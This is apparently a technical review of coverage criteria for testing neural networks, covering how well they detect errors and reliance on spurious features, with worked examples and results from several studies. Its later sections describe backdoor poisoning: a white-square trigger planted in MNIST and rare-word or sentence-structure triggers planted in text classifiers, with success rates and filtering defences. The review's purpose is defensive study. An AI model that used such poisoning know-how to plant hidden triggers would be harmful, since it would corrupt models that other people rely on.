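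Coverage tends to rise with any new input, so enlarging a test suite makes it hard to tell whether coverage tracks errors. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A suite of 5,000 photographs had a k-multisection coverage of 58.53 percent. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83 percent, but adding 5,000 ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.50 percent.

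Chen and colleagues therefore compared only suites of equal size. They used nine pairs of a data set and a model, covering tasks from handwritten digits to steering angles and spoken words. For each combination of pair, attack method and suite size (100, 500 or 1,000 inputs), they built 500 suites, each with a random ratio of ordinary to adversarial inputs. They then calculated how each suite's coverage correlated with its share of adversarial inputs. They also correlated coverage with the share of inputs that the model got wrong, which differs from the adversarial share because some attacks fail and models also get some ordinary inputs wrong.

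A correlation of +1 means that coverage rises exactly linearly with the share of errors, −1 that it falls exactly linearly, and 0 that there is no linear trend. For example, if three test suites contain 10, 50 and 90 percent errors and have coverage of 61, 63 and 65 percent, the correlation is +1. It would still be +1 if the coverage values were 61.0, 61.1 and 61.2 percent, so a high correlation does not guarantee that the difference in coverage is large enough to be useful.

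Comparing test suites of equal size matters particularly for k-multisection coverage. Chen and colleagues divided each neuron's range into 1,000 sections. One input can reach at most one section per neuron, so a suite of 100 inputs can cover at most 10 percent of the sections, and a suite of 500 at most 50 percent.

### The doubts of 2019 and 2020

None of the five structural criteria in the study (neuron coverage and four from DeepGauge) generally had a moderate or strong positive correlation with either measure of errors. Strong neuron activation coverage did best of the five, which suggests that unusually high activations carry some information about errors. Chen and colleagues tried sign-sign coverage only in a small separate experiment because it takes so long to compute.

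Surprise coverage did better. Its likelihood-based version had a moderate to extremely strong positive correlation in more than half of the subjects. Chen and colleagues concluded that measuring how a test input differs from the training data is more promising than counting which neurons it activates, although the results varied between subjects and the method has parameters that are hard to set. The result probably depends on the kind of error, since an attack pushes an image towards activations that training pictures of the predicted class seldom produce, and a feeder in plain view need not cause such unusual activations.

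Two papers from 2019 had already raised similar doubts. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial inputs lie almost everywhere in the finely divided space that such criteria define, while natural inputs are sparse in it. A generator may therefore find many failures because it searches for adversarial inputs, not because of its coverage. *There Is Limited Correlation Between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) bases the finding in its title on a comparison of 100 networks. Robustness here means that small alterations to an input don't change the network's answer.

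In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) modified existing attacks to reward higher neuron coverage when generating test images. The suites with higher coverage exposed fewer defects, their images looked less natural, and the network's predictions for them were concentrated on fewer classes.

The usual score for the last of these, output diversity, is 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all classes and 0 if they are all the same. With ten classes, a suite whose answers are split evenly between two of them scores log 2 / log 10, or about 0.30. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that suites that activated more of the network produced less varied answers.

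Guo and colleagues note that publications dipped slightly in 2021, which they connect with this scepticism, and grew again from 2022 as researchers designed criteria meant to address it.

### A closer look at NLC

NLC was among the most successful of these newer criteria. Yuan and colleagues had drawn up eight requirements for a good criterion, including that it should describe continuous activations and need no parameters, and NLC was the only criterion to meet all eight. In January 2026, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argued that it should not count as a coverage criterion at all. (Two of the five authors, Kim and Yoo, had helped to invent surprise coverage, a rival, but their objections are mostly arithmetic that anyone can repeat.)

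Their main objection is that adding a test can lower the score, which testers would not accept in a measure of code coverage. If two inputs give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more inputs with activations of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

Yuan and colleagues had foreseen this and proposed ignoring any input that lowers the score. The result then depends on the order of the tests. Starting with +10 and −10 gives 100, because the other two inputs are ignored, while starting with +5 and −5 gives 25, which rises to 62.5 once the other two are added. Kim and colleagues measured the effect by shuffling two test sets 20 times for each of three image classifiers. Depending on the classifier, the lowest score was 0.84 to 4.22 percent below the highest on CIFAR-10 and 7.46 to 10.42 percent below it on ImageNet. The ImageNet gap is large enough to reverse the ranking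 of two similar suites.

The measure also sums over layers, and the last layer accounted for more than 89 percent of the total in every case. It therefore mostly describes one layer, although Yuan and colleagues designed it to describe all of them. Within a layer, different patterns of correlation can produce the same score, as Kim and colleagues show with two examples of three neurons. In one, the first neuron is correlated with the second and the second with the third, while in the other only the first and third are correlated. This is a serious limitation for spurious features, because whether a correlation is harmless depends on which neurons are involved.

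Kim and colleagues suggest the determinant as a better summary of the covariances. It measures the volume that the activations spread over, and for two neurons it is the product of the variances minus the square of the covariance. It seems to work well on the cow network. The original suite gives 0.25 · 0.25 − 0.25² = 0, since the two neurons always move together. Adding the two pictures that break the correlation, which NLC penalises, raises the determinant to 0.0625. It would be harder to use on a large layer, where the determinant is zero whenever the suite has no more inputs than the layer has neurons, or whenever one neuron duplicates another. It also takes more computation, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it would not fix NLC's other faults.

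Kim and colleagues also challenge the evidence for NLC. Yuan and colleagues had ranked test suites in advance and checked which criteria reproduced the ranking. For example, they assumed that 10,000 real photographs deserve a higher score than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs. Kim and colleagues reply that this ranking might not match how a network processes the images. They found that noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen photographs produced nearly the same distribution of activations as the full set. When the 100 photographs came from a single cluster, the distribution differed from the full set's almost 200 times as much.

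Yuan and colleagues had also assumed that images altered by an attack, but not enough to change the model's answer, make a weaker suite than the unaltered test set. Kim and colleagues tried both suites on 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The altered images killed 46 and the original test set killed 44. This difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it casts doubt on the assumption that they are worse.

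NLC therefore has less support than it seemed to have in 2023. It may still be useful for guiding a generator. Yuan and colleagues tested that use separately, with a method that Kim and colleagues consider sound.

### Language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small image classifiers. Of the studies that Guo and colleagues reviewed, 64 used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 50 used some version of LeNet. In October 2026, Ren and colleagues published a study of language models ranging from ALBERT, with 12 million parameters, to a LLaMA model with 7 billion. They tested neuron coverage, the k-multisection and two boundary criteria, NLC with and without the rule that ignores inputs which lower the score, and a newer criterion called causality-aware coverage, which counts the connections between neurons where the test data still indicate an influence after adjusting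 for other neurons.

An experiment on whether coverage responds to errors started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. These texts were altered to make two sets, one that the model now got wrong and another, with similar alterations, that it still got right. For example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" leaves the model's answer unchanged, while misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changes it. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of an error on coverage from the effect of having a new text.

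Adding the texts with errors raised most scores. Boundary coverage of the larger model went from 45.0 to 67.5 percent with one attack method. But the harmless alterations raised scores nearly as much. For models of that type, texts with errors raised boundary coverage by 22.1 percentage points and harmless ones by 21.6. Averaged over all criteria and model types, the difference was about 0.3 points. It was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 combinations, so the criteria do seem to detect something about errors, though Ren and colleagues consider it too little to be of practical use. Some scores also could not rise. BERT, a model with 110 million parameters, had 100 percent neuron coverage at the lowest threshold before any altered texts were added.

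Coverage did much better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with a larger and a smaller set of slightly altered copies of a few of them. They expected the originals to score highest and the smaller set of copies lowest. The scores followed this order in 26 of 33 cases for classification, and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. Kim and colleagues reject this sort of ranking, and the result depends on the assumption that the copies are less varied. A second comparison is harder to dispute. Ren and colleagues expected 5,000 texts from two classes to score higher than 5,000 from one class, and those to score higher than 2,500 from the same class. The scores followed this order in 30 of 33 cases.

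Coverage also helped their generator. They made 10,000 altered texts from 1,000 seeds, first at random and then with guidance from one or more criteria:

| Guidance | Texts that changed the answer | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 s |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 s |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 s |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 s |

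Neuron coverage alone made almost no difference. All three criteria together produced 29 percent more failures than random alteration, which seems worth having, even if Ren and colleagues describe the gain as slight. But they compared equal numbers of texts rather than equal computing time, so random alteration might catch up if it used the extra time to try more texts. On translation and summarisation, guidance by all three criteria lowered a standard quality score by 10.65 percent, compared with 7.11 percent for random alteration, and took more than two hours.

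These findings fit the older ones fairly well. Guo and colleagues likewise write that current coverage scores often correlate weakly with error detection, and that surprise-based measures and the model's own uncertainty are usually better at identifying inputs the model will get wrong. They also find no consensus on how to evaluate a coverage criterion. The case for coverage in 2026 is that it can show when a suite lacks variety and can give a generator some help. Little evidence suggests that a suite with a high score will find many errors.

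### Errors are not the same as reliance

Both sides' results have limited bearing on spurious features, because most of these studies count adversarial inputs. Kim and colleagues write that existing work has evaluated coverage on little else, and recommend trying it on a wider range of faults. An adversarial image contains a small alteration calculated to fool the network, whereas the classifiers got the unaltered photograph of bees on a feeder wrong because of something common in their training data. Coverage might respond to either kind of error without responding to the other.

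In their second comparison, Chen and colleagues counted all misclassified inputs. This comes closer to measuring reliance on spurious features because it includes mistakes such as the fountains labelled "fireboat". But like held-out accuracy, a count of errors doesn't show what caused them, and it leaves out the images of hummingbirds at feeders that the network classifies correctly for the wrong reason.

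The studies with suites of equal size also vary the test suite while keeping the model fixed, so they can't show whether coverage reveals reliance on the feeder. That would require running the same suite on a classifier that relies on the feeder and one that does not, and comparing their coverage. Dong and colleagues did compare many models, but they looked at robustness to small alterations.

Guo and colleagues sort the experiments in their survey by what researchers compared with coverage, and spurious features are not among the categories. The closest category is fairness. Zheng and colleagues measured coverage before and after applying methods that reduce a model's bias. This at least compares models that differ in what they rely on. But fairness research often concerns attributes such as sex or age, and a model can treat groups unequally for reasons other than a spurious feature. Some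 studies have also added backdoor inputs, which contain a trigger planted in the training data. The section on planted features discusses coverage on this kind of poisoned data.

A direct experiment would not be hard to set up with the dog pictures of Spawrious, where researchers control both the breed and the background. They could build test suites of equal size with a growing share of unfamiliar pairings and measure coverage for each. Ren and colleagues' results on variety give some reason to expect coverage to rise with that share. But their harmless misspellings also raised coverage, so the experiment would need control pictures that are just as new to the network but keep each breed on its usual background. If coverage rose equally for both, it would be responding only to the pictures' novelty. If it rose more for the unfamiliar pairings, testers could use it to choose pictures that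 break the correlation between breed and background. They would still have to check the network's answers to those pictures to find out whether it relies on the background.

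## Coverage of decision paths

Most of the criteria in the previous section ignore how much a neuron affects the network's answer. *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with Neuron Path Coverage. The tester finds the neurons that contributed most to each prediction, then measures how many different patterns of these neurons a test suite produces.

Xie and colleagues compare these patterns to the paths through a program. Each of the four paths through the swimming pool function has a meaning that a tester can check against the price list. If a network has anything similar, a tester looking for spurious features would want to find a path that runs through the background.

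### Tracing an answer back through the network

The method uses layer-wise relevance propagation (Bach et al., 2015), a technique for explaining single predictions. The technique starts with the logit of the predicted class and divides it among the neurons of the previous layer. Each neuron's share is called its relevance. The technique then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, and continues back to the pixels.

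Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, give the rule for layers in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer. A later neuron k passes this much relevance to an earlier neuron j:

(activation of j · weight from j to k) / (sum of these products over j's whole layer) · relevance of k

Neuron j adds up what it receives from all later neurons. Each later neuron passes on all of its relevance, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. This is the conservation rule:

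logit = sum of relevances in the last hidden layer = … = sum of relevances of the pixels

Suppose a small network looks at a cow on grass. Its first layer has a horn neuron with an activation of 3, a leg neuron with 1 and a grass neuron with 1.5. Two neurons, P and Q, form the second layer:

P = horns + legs = 3 + 1 = 4

Q = 0.5 · legs + grass = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2

logit for "cow" = P + 3 · Q = 4 + 6 = 10

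In the backward pass, P receives a relevance of 4 and Q receives 6. P passes 3 to the horn neuron and 1 to the leg neuron. Q passes 1.5 to the leg neuron and 4.5 to the grass neuron.

| Neuron | Layer | Activation | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horns | first | 3 | 3 |
| Legs | first | 1 | 2.5 |
| Grass | first | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| P | second | 4 | 4 |
| Q | second | 2 | 6 |

The relevances in each layer add up to 10. The grass neuron has the highest relevance in its layer, although its activation is only half that of the horn neuron. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 2 would not count the grass neuron. Relevance can also be negative, which means the neuron provided evidence against the class.

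### From one picture's path to a decision graph

To find the decision path of a picture, the tester goes through each layer and selects neurons with positive relevance, from most to least relevant, until their relevances add up to more than a fraction α of the logit. Xie and colleagues call the selected neurons critical.

With α = 0.7, the selected relevances in each layer of the example must sum to more than 7. Grass and horns total 7.5, so the leg neuron is left out. In the second layer, Q has only 6, so P is added. The path is {grass, horns} followed by {P, Q}.

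The size and similarity of the paths depend heavily on α. On a network for ten ImageNet classes, α = 1 produced paths that contained 98.8 percent of the neurons in an average layer, and paths from different classes were 97.9 percent alike. With α = 0.7, these figures dropped to 41.1 and 32.2 percent. Lowering α therefore makes it easier to distinguish one decision from another, but setting it too low leaves out neurons that matter.

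Xie and colleagues compute the path of every training picture and write it as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per neuron. For each class, they take the pictures the network assigned to it and use a standard clustering algorithm to sort their lists into k groups. They then merge the paths in each group, keeping a neuron if the share of the group's paths that contain it exceeds a second threshold, β. If grass occurs in nine of ten cow paths, horns in eight and legs in four, the merged path for β = 0.7 contains grass and horns.

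The merged paths of all classes form the decision graph, which corresponds to a program's flow chart. In the experiments, each class had four or seven groups, so a network with ten classes had 40 or 70 merged paths.

There is mixed evidence that the groups correspond to anything real. Xie and colleagues measured the overlap between two paths by dividing the number of neurons in both paths by the number in at least one. On a network for MNIST digits, paths from the same group overlapped by 0.708 on average. Paths from different groups of the same digit overlapped by only 0.381, about the same as paths from two different digits. On the ImageNet network, however, paths from the same group overlapped no more (0.546) than paths from the same class did before grouping (0.549).

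### The two coverage scores

Structure-based coverage applies this measure of overlap to test pictures. The tester computes a picture's path and compares it, layer by layer, with every merged path of the class that the network predicted. The range of overlaps from 0 to 1 has m equal sections:

structure-based coverage = sections reached / (classes · groups per class · layers · m)

With m = 4, the merged path {grass, horns}, {P, Q} has eight sections over its two layers. A second cow on grass with the same path has an overlap of 1 in both layers and reaches the top section of each. For a cow on a beach, with the same horns and legs but a grass activation of 0, P is still 4, Q drops to 0.5, and the logit falls to 5.5. The relevances are 3 for horns, 2.5 for legs and 0 for grass, so the path becomes {horns, legs}, {P}. Its overlaps with the merged path are 1/3 and 1/2, which both lie in the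 section from 0.25 to 0.5. If the network still classifies the picture as a cow, the number of covered sections rises from two to four.

Activation-based coverage also considers how strongly the neurons respond. In each group, the tester finds the training picture whose path is most like the test picture's and measures the distance between the two pictures' activations on the merged path. For the cow on the beach, the horn activations are equal and the grass activations differ by 1.5, so the distance in the first layer is 1.5. The tester divides the range of distances into sections and counts the sections in the same way.

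The size of the test suite also limits these scores. Each picture has one predicted class and reaches at most one section per merged path and layer. With ten classes and the 200 sections Xie and colleagues used, a picture can add at most 1/2,000 to either score, so a suite of 1,000 pictures can't score above 50 percent.

### What happens when the critical neurons are switched off

Xie and colleagues tested whether their paths affect the network's decisions. They used five networks: one for MNIST, two for CIFAR-10, one for house numbers from street photographs, and the one for ten ImageNet classes. For each training picture, they masked the critical neurons by setting their outputs to zero and ran the network again. The network's prediction changed for 98.9 percent of the pictures on average.

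Masking is an intervention. The experimenter changes neurons while keeping the picture the same, so any difference in the answer must come from that change. The definition of reliance has the same form, except that the change is to a feature of the picture. Masking gives better evidence about how the network decides than a correlation between coverage and errors does.

But the 98.9 percent is less impressive than it looks. The critical neurons carry more than 70 percent of the logit by construction, so masking them removes most of the evidence for the class, and it would be odd if the answer survived. The reverse experiment is more informative. When Xie and colleagues masked all the other neurons and kept the critical ones, at most 2.1 percent of answers changed on four of the networks at the chosen values of α, although the paths included only 13 to 23 percent of the neurons in an average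 layer. On the ImageNet network 12.5 percent changed. (They had selected α partly by how well it did on this test, but they report similar trends on test pictures.)

Masking parts of a path gave more varied results. On one CIFAR-10 network, masking the most relevant fifth of the critical neurons changed 97.9 percent of answers, and masking the least relevant fifth changed 22.6 percent. On the other CIFAR-10 network, masking the most relevant fifth changed only 9.1 percent, even though masking the whole path changed them all. The evidence in that network seems to be spread over many neurons that can substitute for each other. If a tester masked one grass neuron in such a network and the answer stayed the same, the network might still rely on grass through other neurons.

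Masking a whole path also can't distinguish a good reason from a bad one, as the two cow networks from the worked example show. In the network that relies on grass, a cow on grass scores 0.5. The rule above assigns 0.3 to the background neuron and 0.2 to the object neuron, with the constant's share spread over both. In the sound network, these shares are swapped. With α = 0.7, the selected relevances must add up to more than 0.35, so both neurons are critical in both networks. The two networks therefore have the same path, and masking it lowers the score to −0.5 and changes the answer in both.

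Masking only the background neuron does distinguish them, but again only if the tester knows which neuron that is. Zeroing many neurons at once may also put a large network into a state that no picture would produce, and its answer in that state may be a poor guide to how it handles real pictures.

### Errors, variety and cost

Xie and colleagues tested whether path coverage responds to errors. They took suites of 1,000 ordinary test pictures and replaced 1 to 10 percent of the pictures with unaltered ones that the network got wrong in one series, and with adversarial images in another. They kept suite size constant, so this experiment avoids the main weakness of the early coverage studies.

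In most cases, both path scores rose with the share of errors, and they rose more steadily than six other criteria did. For unaltered pictures, neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage generally rose too. Xie and colleagues scaled each criterion's changes to its own range, so their graphs show the direction of a change but not its size. They also replaced pictures only with errors, so the scores may be responding to novelty rather than to error.

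Xie and colleagues also tested the link between coverage and output diversity, the variety of a network's answers. For structure-based coverage, the average correlation was 0.61 with suites of 100 pictures and 0.87 with suites of 500. The second figure is strong, and higher than the 0.53 for k-multisection coverage at the same size. The activation-based figures need more caution, because the reported averages are 0.60 and 0.89, but the four correlations behind each figure average only about 0.30 and 0.49, respectively.

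When testing for reliance on spurious features, variety within each class matters more than variety in the model's outputs. A test suite with equal numbers of cows and camels could have perfect output diversity even if every cow is on grass and every camel is on sand.

Path coverage takes a moderate amount of computation. Scoring 1,000 pictures took 9 to 120 seconds for structure-based coverage and 10 to 203 seconds for activation-based coverage, compared with 0.7 to 30 seconds for neuron coverage. The tester must also compute the paths of all training pictures once. The method works for classifiers without loops, since relevance is harder to trace through networks with loops. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) lists path coverage among the coverage criteria and reports that using such criteria to decide which tests to examine first was ineffective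 and took a lot of computation.

### Cows on beaches and feeders without birds

The decision graph is built from the training pictures, which is a serious problem for detecting reliance on spurious features. If most cows in training stood on grass, the grass neuron is in most cow paths and survives the merging. The graph then includes grass as part of the network's normal logic for "cow", and no step in the procedure checks that logic against what a cow is.

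Xie and colleagues give two reasons why a network might fail on an input. It may use unknown logic, where the input's path resembles none of the merged paths, or incorrect logic, where the input follows a familiar path that belongs to the wrong class. Their example of incorrect logic is a dog whose path is similar to a cat's. The photograph of bees on a feeder is probably another case of it. If the feeder accounts for most of the "hummingbird" logit, the picture's path will closely resemble that of a real hummingbird at a feeder. Its overlap with the merged path will then fall in a high section that ordinary hummingbird pictures have already reached, so coverage will hardly rise.

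A cow on a beach is more likely to raise coverage, as it did in the example, but this depends on the network's answer, because the tester compares the picture only with paths of the predicted class. Suppose the logit is 5.5 for "cow" and 4 for "camel". The network correctly answers "cow", and coverage rises because the path is unusual for a cow. Now suppose the network relies heavily on sand and the logit for "camel" is 6. The network wrongly answers "camel", so the tester traces relevance back from the camel logit and compares the result with camel paths. If sand neurons dominate those paths, the picture fits them well and coverage could stay almost flat.

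When coverage rises, the tester learns only that the combination of critical neurons is new. A cow photographed from behind might raise coverage just as much. The tester still needs an oracle to judge whether the network's answer is correct, and a picture that differs only in the grass to check whether the grass caused that answer.

### Could a person inspect the paths?

A defender of the method could reply that the score matters less than the interpretability Xie and colleagues claim for their criterion. A person who found a neuron that responds to grass in the merged path for "cow" would have learned something that neuron coverage could not have shown.

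This would take a lot of work, because someone would first have to find out what each critical neuron responds to. The merged paths on the ImageNet network contained 49 percent of the neurons in an average layer. With four groups per class, all 1,000 ImageNet classes would produce 4,000 merged paths.

It would be easier to look at the pictures in each group. Xie and colleagues show some groups of handwritten digits whose members look alike, including one of fours that resemble nines. With photographs, one group might show hummingbirds at feeders and another hummingbirds at flowers. A person could see this at a glance and would then have reason to test whether the network relies on the feeder. This could work for the feeder because it appears in only some of the hummingbird training pictures. It would be less useful for a correlation without exceptions. If every cow stands on grass, every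 group of cows does too, so grass would not distinguish one group from another.

A third option is to trace relevance back to the pixels and check whether it falls on the animal or its surroundings. Researchers have also sorted these maps into groups, an approach that appears later as a baseline for tests that change one feature at a time.

In each case the inspection produces a hypothesis. The tester can check it without a coverage score, by masking the neurons in question or, better, by changing the background in the picture.

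### Importance, causes and named features

Gerasimou and colleagues also start from relevance, but use it in a single layer, usually the next-to-last. They add up each neuron's relevance over the training pictures and select those with the highest totals, between 6 and 12 in most of their experiments. They then sort the activations of each selected neuron into groups, such as low and high, and count combinations:

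importance-driven coverage = combinations reached / all possible combinations

This seems better suited than path coverage to testing for reliance on backgrounds. If the two selected neurons respond to horns and grass, with two groups each, full coverage requires pictures that break the correlation, as it does under Sekhon's criterion. Selecting only a few important neurons also keeps the number of combinations lower. Six neurons gave between 64 and 486 combinations, although twelve gave up to 69,984.

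Gerasimou and colleagues tested their coverage criterion with noise and adversarial images, not spurious features, on networks for digits, CIFAR-10 and steering a car. In one experiment they added noise either to the most relevant 2 percent of pixels or to the same number of random pixels. Noise on relevant pixels gave slightly higher coverage, for example 65.8 percent compared with 64.2 percent on one digit network. They describe the suites with noise on relevant pixels as semantically diverse. But relevant pixels are the ones the network uses, so they would include the grass in a network that relies on grass.

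Ji, Ma and colleagues proposed causality-aware coverage in *CC*, and Ren and colleagues later tried it on language models. It scores a test suite by the new causal relations between neurons that the suite exercises. A relation can be causal inside the network even when it involves a spurious feature. In a network that relies on grass to recognize cows, the grass neuron causes the answer "cow", so a criterion that filters out mere correlations between neurons will keep that relation.

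Of the criteria discussed here, causality-aware coverage has come closest to being tested on spurious features. The method's code repository, ZhenlanJi's *DL_CC*, lists backdoor inputs among the test material, alongside adversarial examples and varied real pictures. The trigger in a backdoor input is a planted spurious feature. However, this test doesn't show whether the criterion would help a tester who has no such inputs to find one.

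Other researchers have moved from neurons to features. Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues work with patterns in a network's internal representations and give more weight to those with a dominating influence on the decision. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a language model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature gets a description in words. For a set of generated training texts, they define:

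feature activation coverage = task-relevant features active in the generated texts / task-relevant features active in a large reference collection

Li and colleagues use this score to find gaps in the data for further training of language models, where it had a correlation of 0.95 with later performance, but not to look for spurious features. The descriptions would remove much of the work of inspecting paths, but two details of the score's definition would make spurious features harder to find. The score counts each feature separately, so a text or picture containing two features covers both, even if they never appear apart. A language model also first selects the features relevant to the task, so it would probably discard a bird feeder when the task is to recognise hummingbirds. A tester looking for spurious features would want to keep those discarded features and change them one at a time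 to see which still affect the output.

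## Experiments with spurious features planted on purpose

Researchers can tell that a test has missed a spurious feature only if they already know the model relies on it. For classifiers trained on ordinary photographs, nobody has a complete list of these features. Neuhaus and colleagues found 322 spurious features in ImageNet, but nobody knows how many they overlooked. Some researchers therefore add a spurious feature to the training data themselves.

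### How the design works

The experimenters choose a cue, such as a white square in the corner of a picture, and make it go with one class in the training data. They train a model and check that it has learned the cue, usually by comparing its answers with and without it. Then they apply the method they want to examine and see whether it reports the cue:

missed-case rate = learned cues that the method fails to report / all learned cues

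Suppose the experimenters plant ten cues, the models learn eight, and the method reports six of those eight. The missed-case rate is 2/8, or 25 percent. If the experimenters had not checked what the models had learned, they would have counted four misses in ten, wrongly including the two cues that the models had not learned.

Studies of natural features can't measure the share of spurious features that a method misses. People can check the features it reports to find its rate of false alarms, but they can't count the spurious features it never reported.

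Planted cues are probably easier to find than natural ones. Experimenters tend to choose simple cues, plant one at a time and tie it very closely to the label. They also know what they are looking for when they read the results. A low missed-case rate on planted cues is therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast of the rate on natural ones.

### A white square that means "seven"

In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) examined coverage criteria by putting a white square in the bottom right corner of 600 of the 60,000 MNIST training digits. They used a known attack that trains a model to output "7" whenever the square appears. The paper also shows CIFAR-10 photographs in which the same square triggers "horse", but its coverage results are for the digits.

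The model classified 98.63 percent of ordinary test digits correctly, but only 10.38 percent of digits with the square. It had clearly learned the cue, since a model that classified every marked digit as a seven would score about the same: roughly one MNIST digit in ten is a seven.

Usman and colleagues then replaced 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 or 10 percent of a suite of 1,000 ordinary test digits with marked ones, keeping the suite size constant. They did the same with adversarial digits on another model. Their tool, DNNCov, measured coverage in 14 settings, including the sign-sign form of MC/DC and three other forms in which one or both neurons need only change in value.

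| Criterion | Setting | More adversarial digits | More marked digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection | 10 and 1,000 sections | rose | rose |
| Boundary | – | rose | rose |
| Strong neuron activation | – | rose | rose |
| Top-k | k = 1,000 | rose | rose |
| Top-k | k = 10 | rose | fell |
| Neuron coverage | threshold 0 | flat | 100% throughout |
| Neuron coverage | thresholds 0.2 and 0.75 | flat | flat |
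| Neuron coverage | threshold 0.5 | rose | fell |
| MC/DC | sign-sign | rose | 0% throughout |
| MC/DC | sign-value and value-sign | rose | fell |
| MC/DC | value-value | flat | 100% throughout |

Coverage rose in ten of the 14 settings for adversarial digits, but in only five for digits with the planted cue. The model misclassified about 90 percent of the digits with the cue and 72 percent of the adversarial ones, so a shortage of errors can't explain the difference. When neuron coverage or MC/DC fell, the drop was small.

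The size of the rises is harder to judge because Usman and colleagues divided each criterion's changes by the range of those changes, so a rise of a tenth of a percentage point can look as large as a rise of twenty points. The top-k result at k = 1,000 is also odd. Raising k should never lower this score, yet on one of their other networks it fell from 88.57 percent at k = 10 to 1.0 percent at k = 1,000, so the tool apparently doesn't follow the usual definition.

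Boundary coverage gives the clearest sign of a real reaction. In the ordinary suites, at most about one picture pushed any given neuron past the same end of its training range. In the suites with 100 marked digits, about 65 pictures did so for at least one neuron. This is surprising if the ranges came from the poisoned training data, which already contained 600 marked digits, and would make more sense if they came from clean digits. But a tester who doesn't know about the square has only the poisoned data, and might see a much weaker reaction.

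Even if coverage had risen sharply, it would not have found the cue unaided, because the experimenters had already put marked digits into the test suite. A tester who had those images and their correct labels would hardly need coverage. Accuracy fell from 98.52 to 89.60 percent as the share of marked digits grew, and anyone who looked at the errors would have seen many digits with a white square classified as "7". A tester with only ordinary digits would have seen neither these errors nor the rise in coverage.

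The experiment also lacks a comparison with a clean model. A white square is unusual in a picture of a digit, so it might activate neurons in new ways even in a network whose answers don't depend on it. The five rises could therefore be due to the square's novelty rather than the network's reliance on it.

### Poisoning and ordinary spurious correlations

The white square is a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants by poisoning the training data. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) argues that backdoors and ordinary spurious correlations are closely related. In both cases, a simple feature occurs with a label in the training data, and the model learns the feature because that is easier than learning the task. The model then does well on most inputs but fails when the feature appears with a different class.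 The paper's example of an ordinary spurious correlation is a model that is meant to judge whether one sentence contradicts another but answers "contradiction" whenever it sees a word such as "nobody" or "never".

If the two are alike, a tool for one should work on the other. He and colleagues borrowed a statistic that other researchers had used to find natural spurious correlations in text. It compares how often a label occurs among the texts that contain a word with how often it occurs overall:

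z = (share of the label among texts with the word − overall share) / √(overall share · (1 − overall share) / number of texts with the word)

Suppose half of the film reviews in a collection are negative, but 95 of the 100 reviews that contain "mb" are negative. Then z = 0.45 / 0.05 = 9. For a word that appears in 100 reviews, 55 of them negative, z is only 1.

He et al. poisoned 20 percent of the training texts in four collections and removed every text containing a word with an extreme score. When the trigger consisted of rare words, this filter caught all the poisoned texts and discarded at most 3.6 percent of the clean ones. When the trigger was a type of sentence structure, it missed between 0.5 and 25.9 percent of the poisoned texts.

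These results support the comparison, but they suggest that planted cues are easier to find than natural ones. He and colleagues could set a very high threshold because the trigger words stood out sharply from ordinary words. A natural cue with a weaker link to the label would fall below that threshold and be missed.

An attacker also usually changes the labels, so a person could spot the poisoned data by checking for errors such as threes labelled "7". Checking labels would not reveal a naturally occurring spurious feature, such as the feeder in photos of hummingbirds, because those photos are labelled correctly. The attacker also chooses a trigger that overrides everything else in the input, whereas a natural feature such as grass may only make the answer "cow" somewhat more likely.

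The rarity of the planted feature matters most for coverage. The feeder appears in up to 30 percent of the hummingbird training pictures, while the square appears in 1 percent of the training digits and in none of the ordinary test digits. Poisoning 1 percent of the training data is enough to plant a backdoor. In one of the text collections, it made the model give the attacker's answer for 87.1 percent of the triggered texts.

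A backdoor therefore resembles the leftover line in the swimming pool program that let visitors aged 99 in free, because ordinary tests don't trigger it. Structural coverage has the best chance of helping in such cases, yet neuron coverage and MC/DC barely reacted, which is strong evidence against using them to look for spurious features. The five settings that did react may not do so for grass or feeders, because ordinary test pictures already contain those.

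### Laughter, wind and ticking clocks

Methods from outside software testing have come closer to properly measuring the rate of missed cases. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) planted five cues in sound recordings by selecting real clips rather than mixing in sounds. For example, every training clip of applause also contained laughter, and no training clip of another class did. For each pair of class and planted sound, they also trained a comparison classifier on clips without that sound.

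Each model was tested on clips with and without the planted sound to check what it had learned. Each score below is the average of two numbers, the share of correct answers on clips of the target class and the share on all other clips.

| Class and planted sound | Score with the sound | Score without it | What the method reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
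| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | nothing about a clock |

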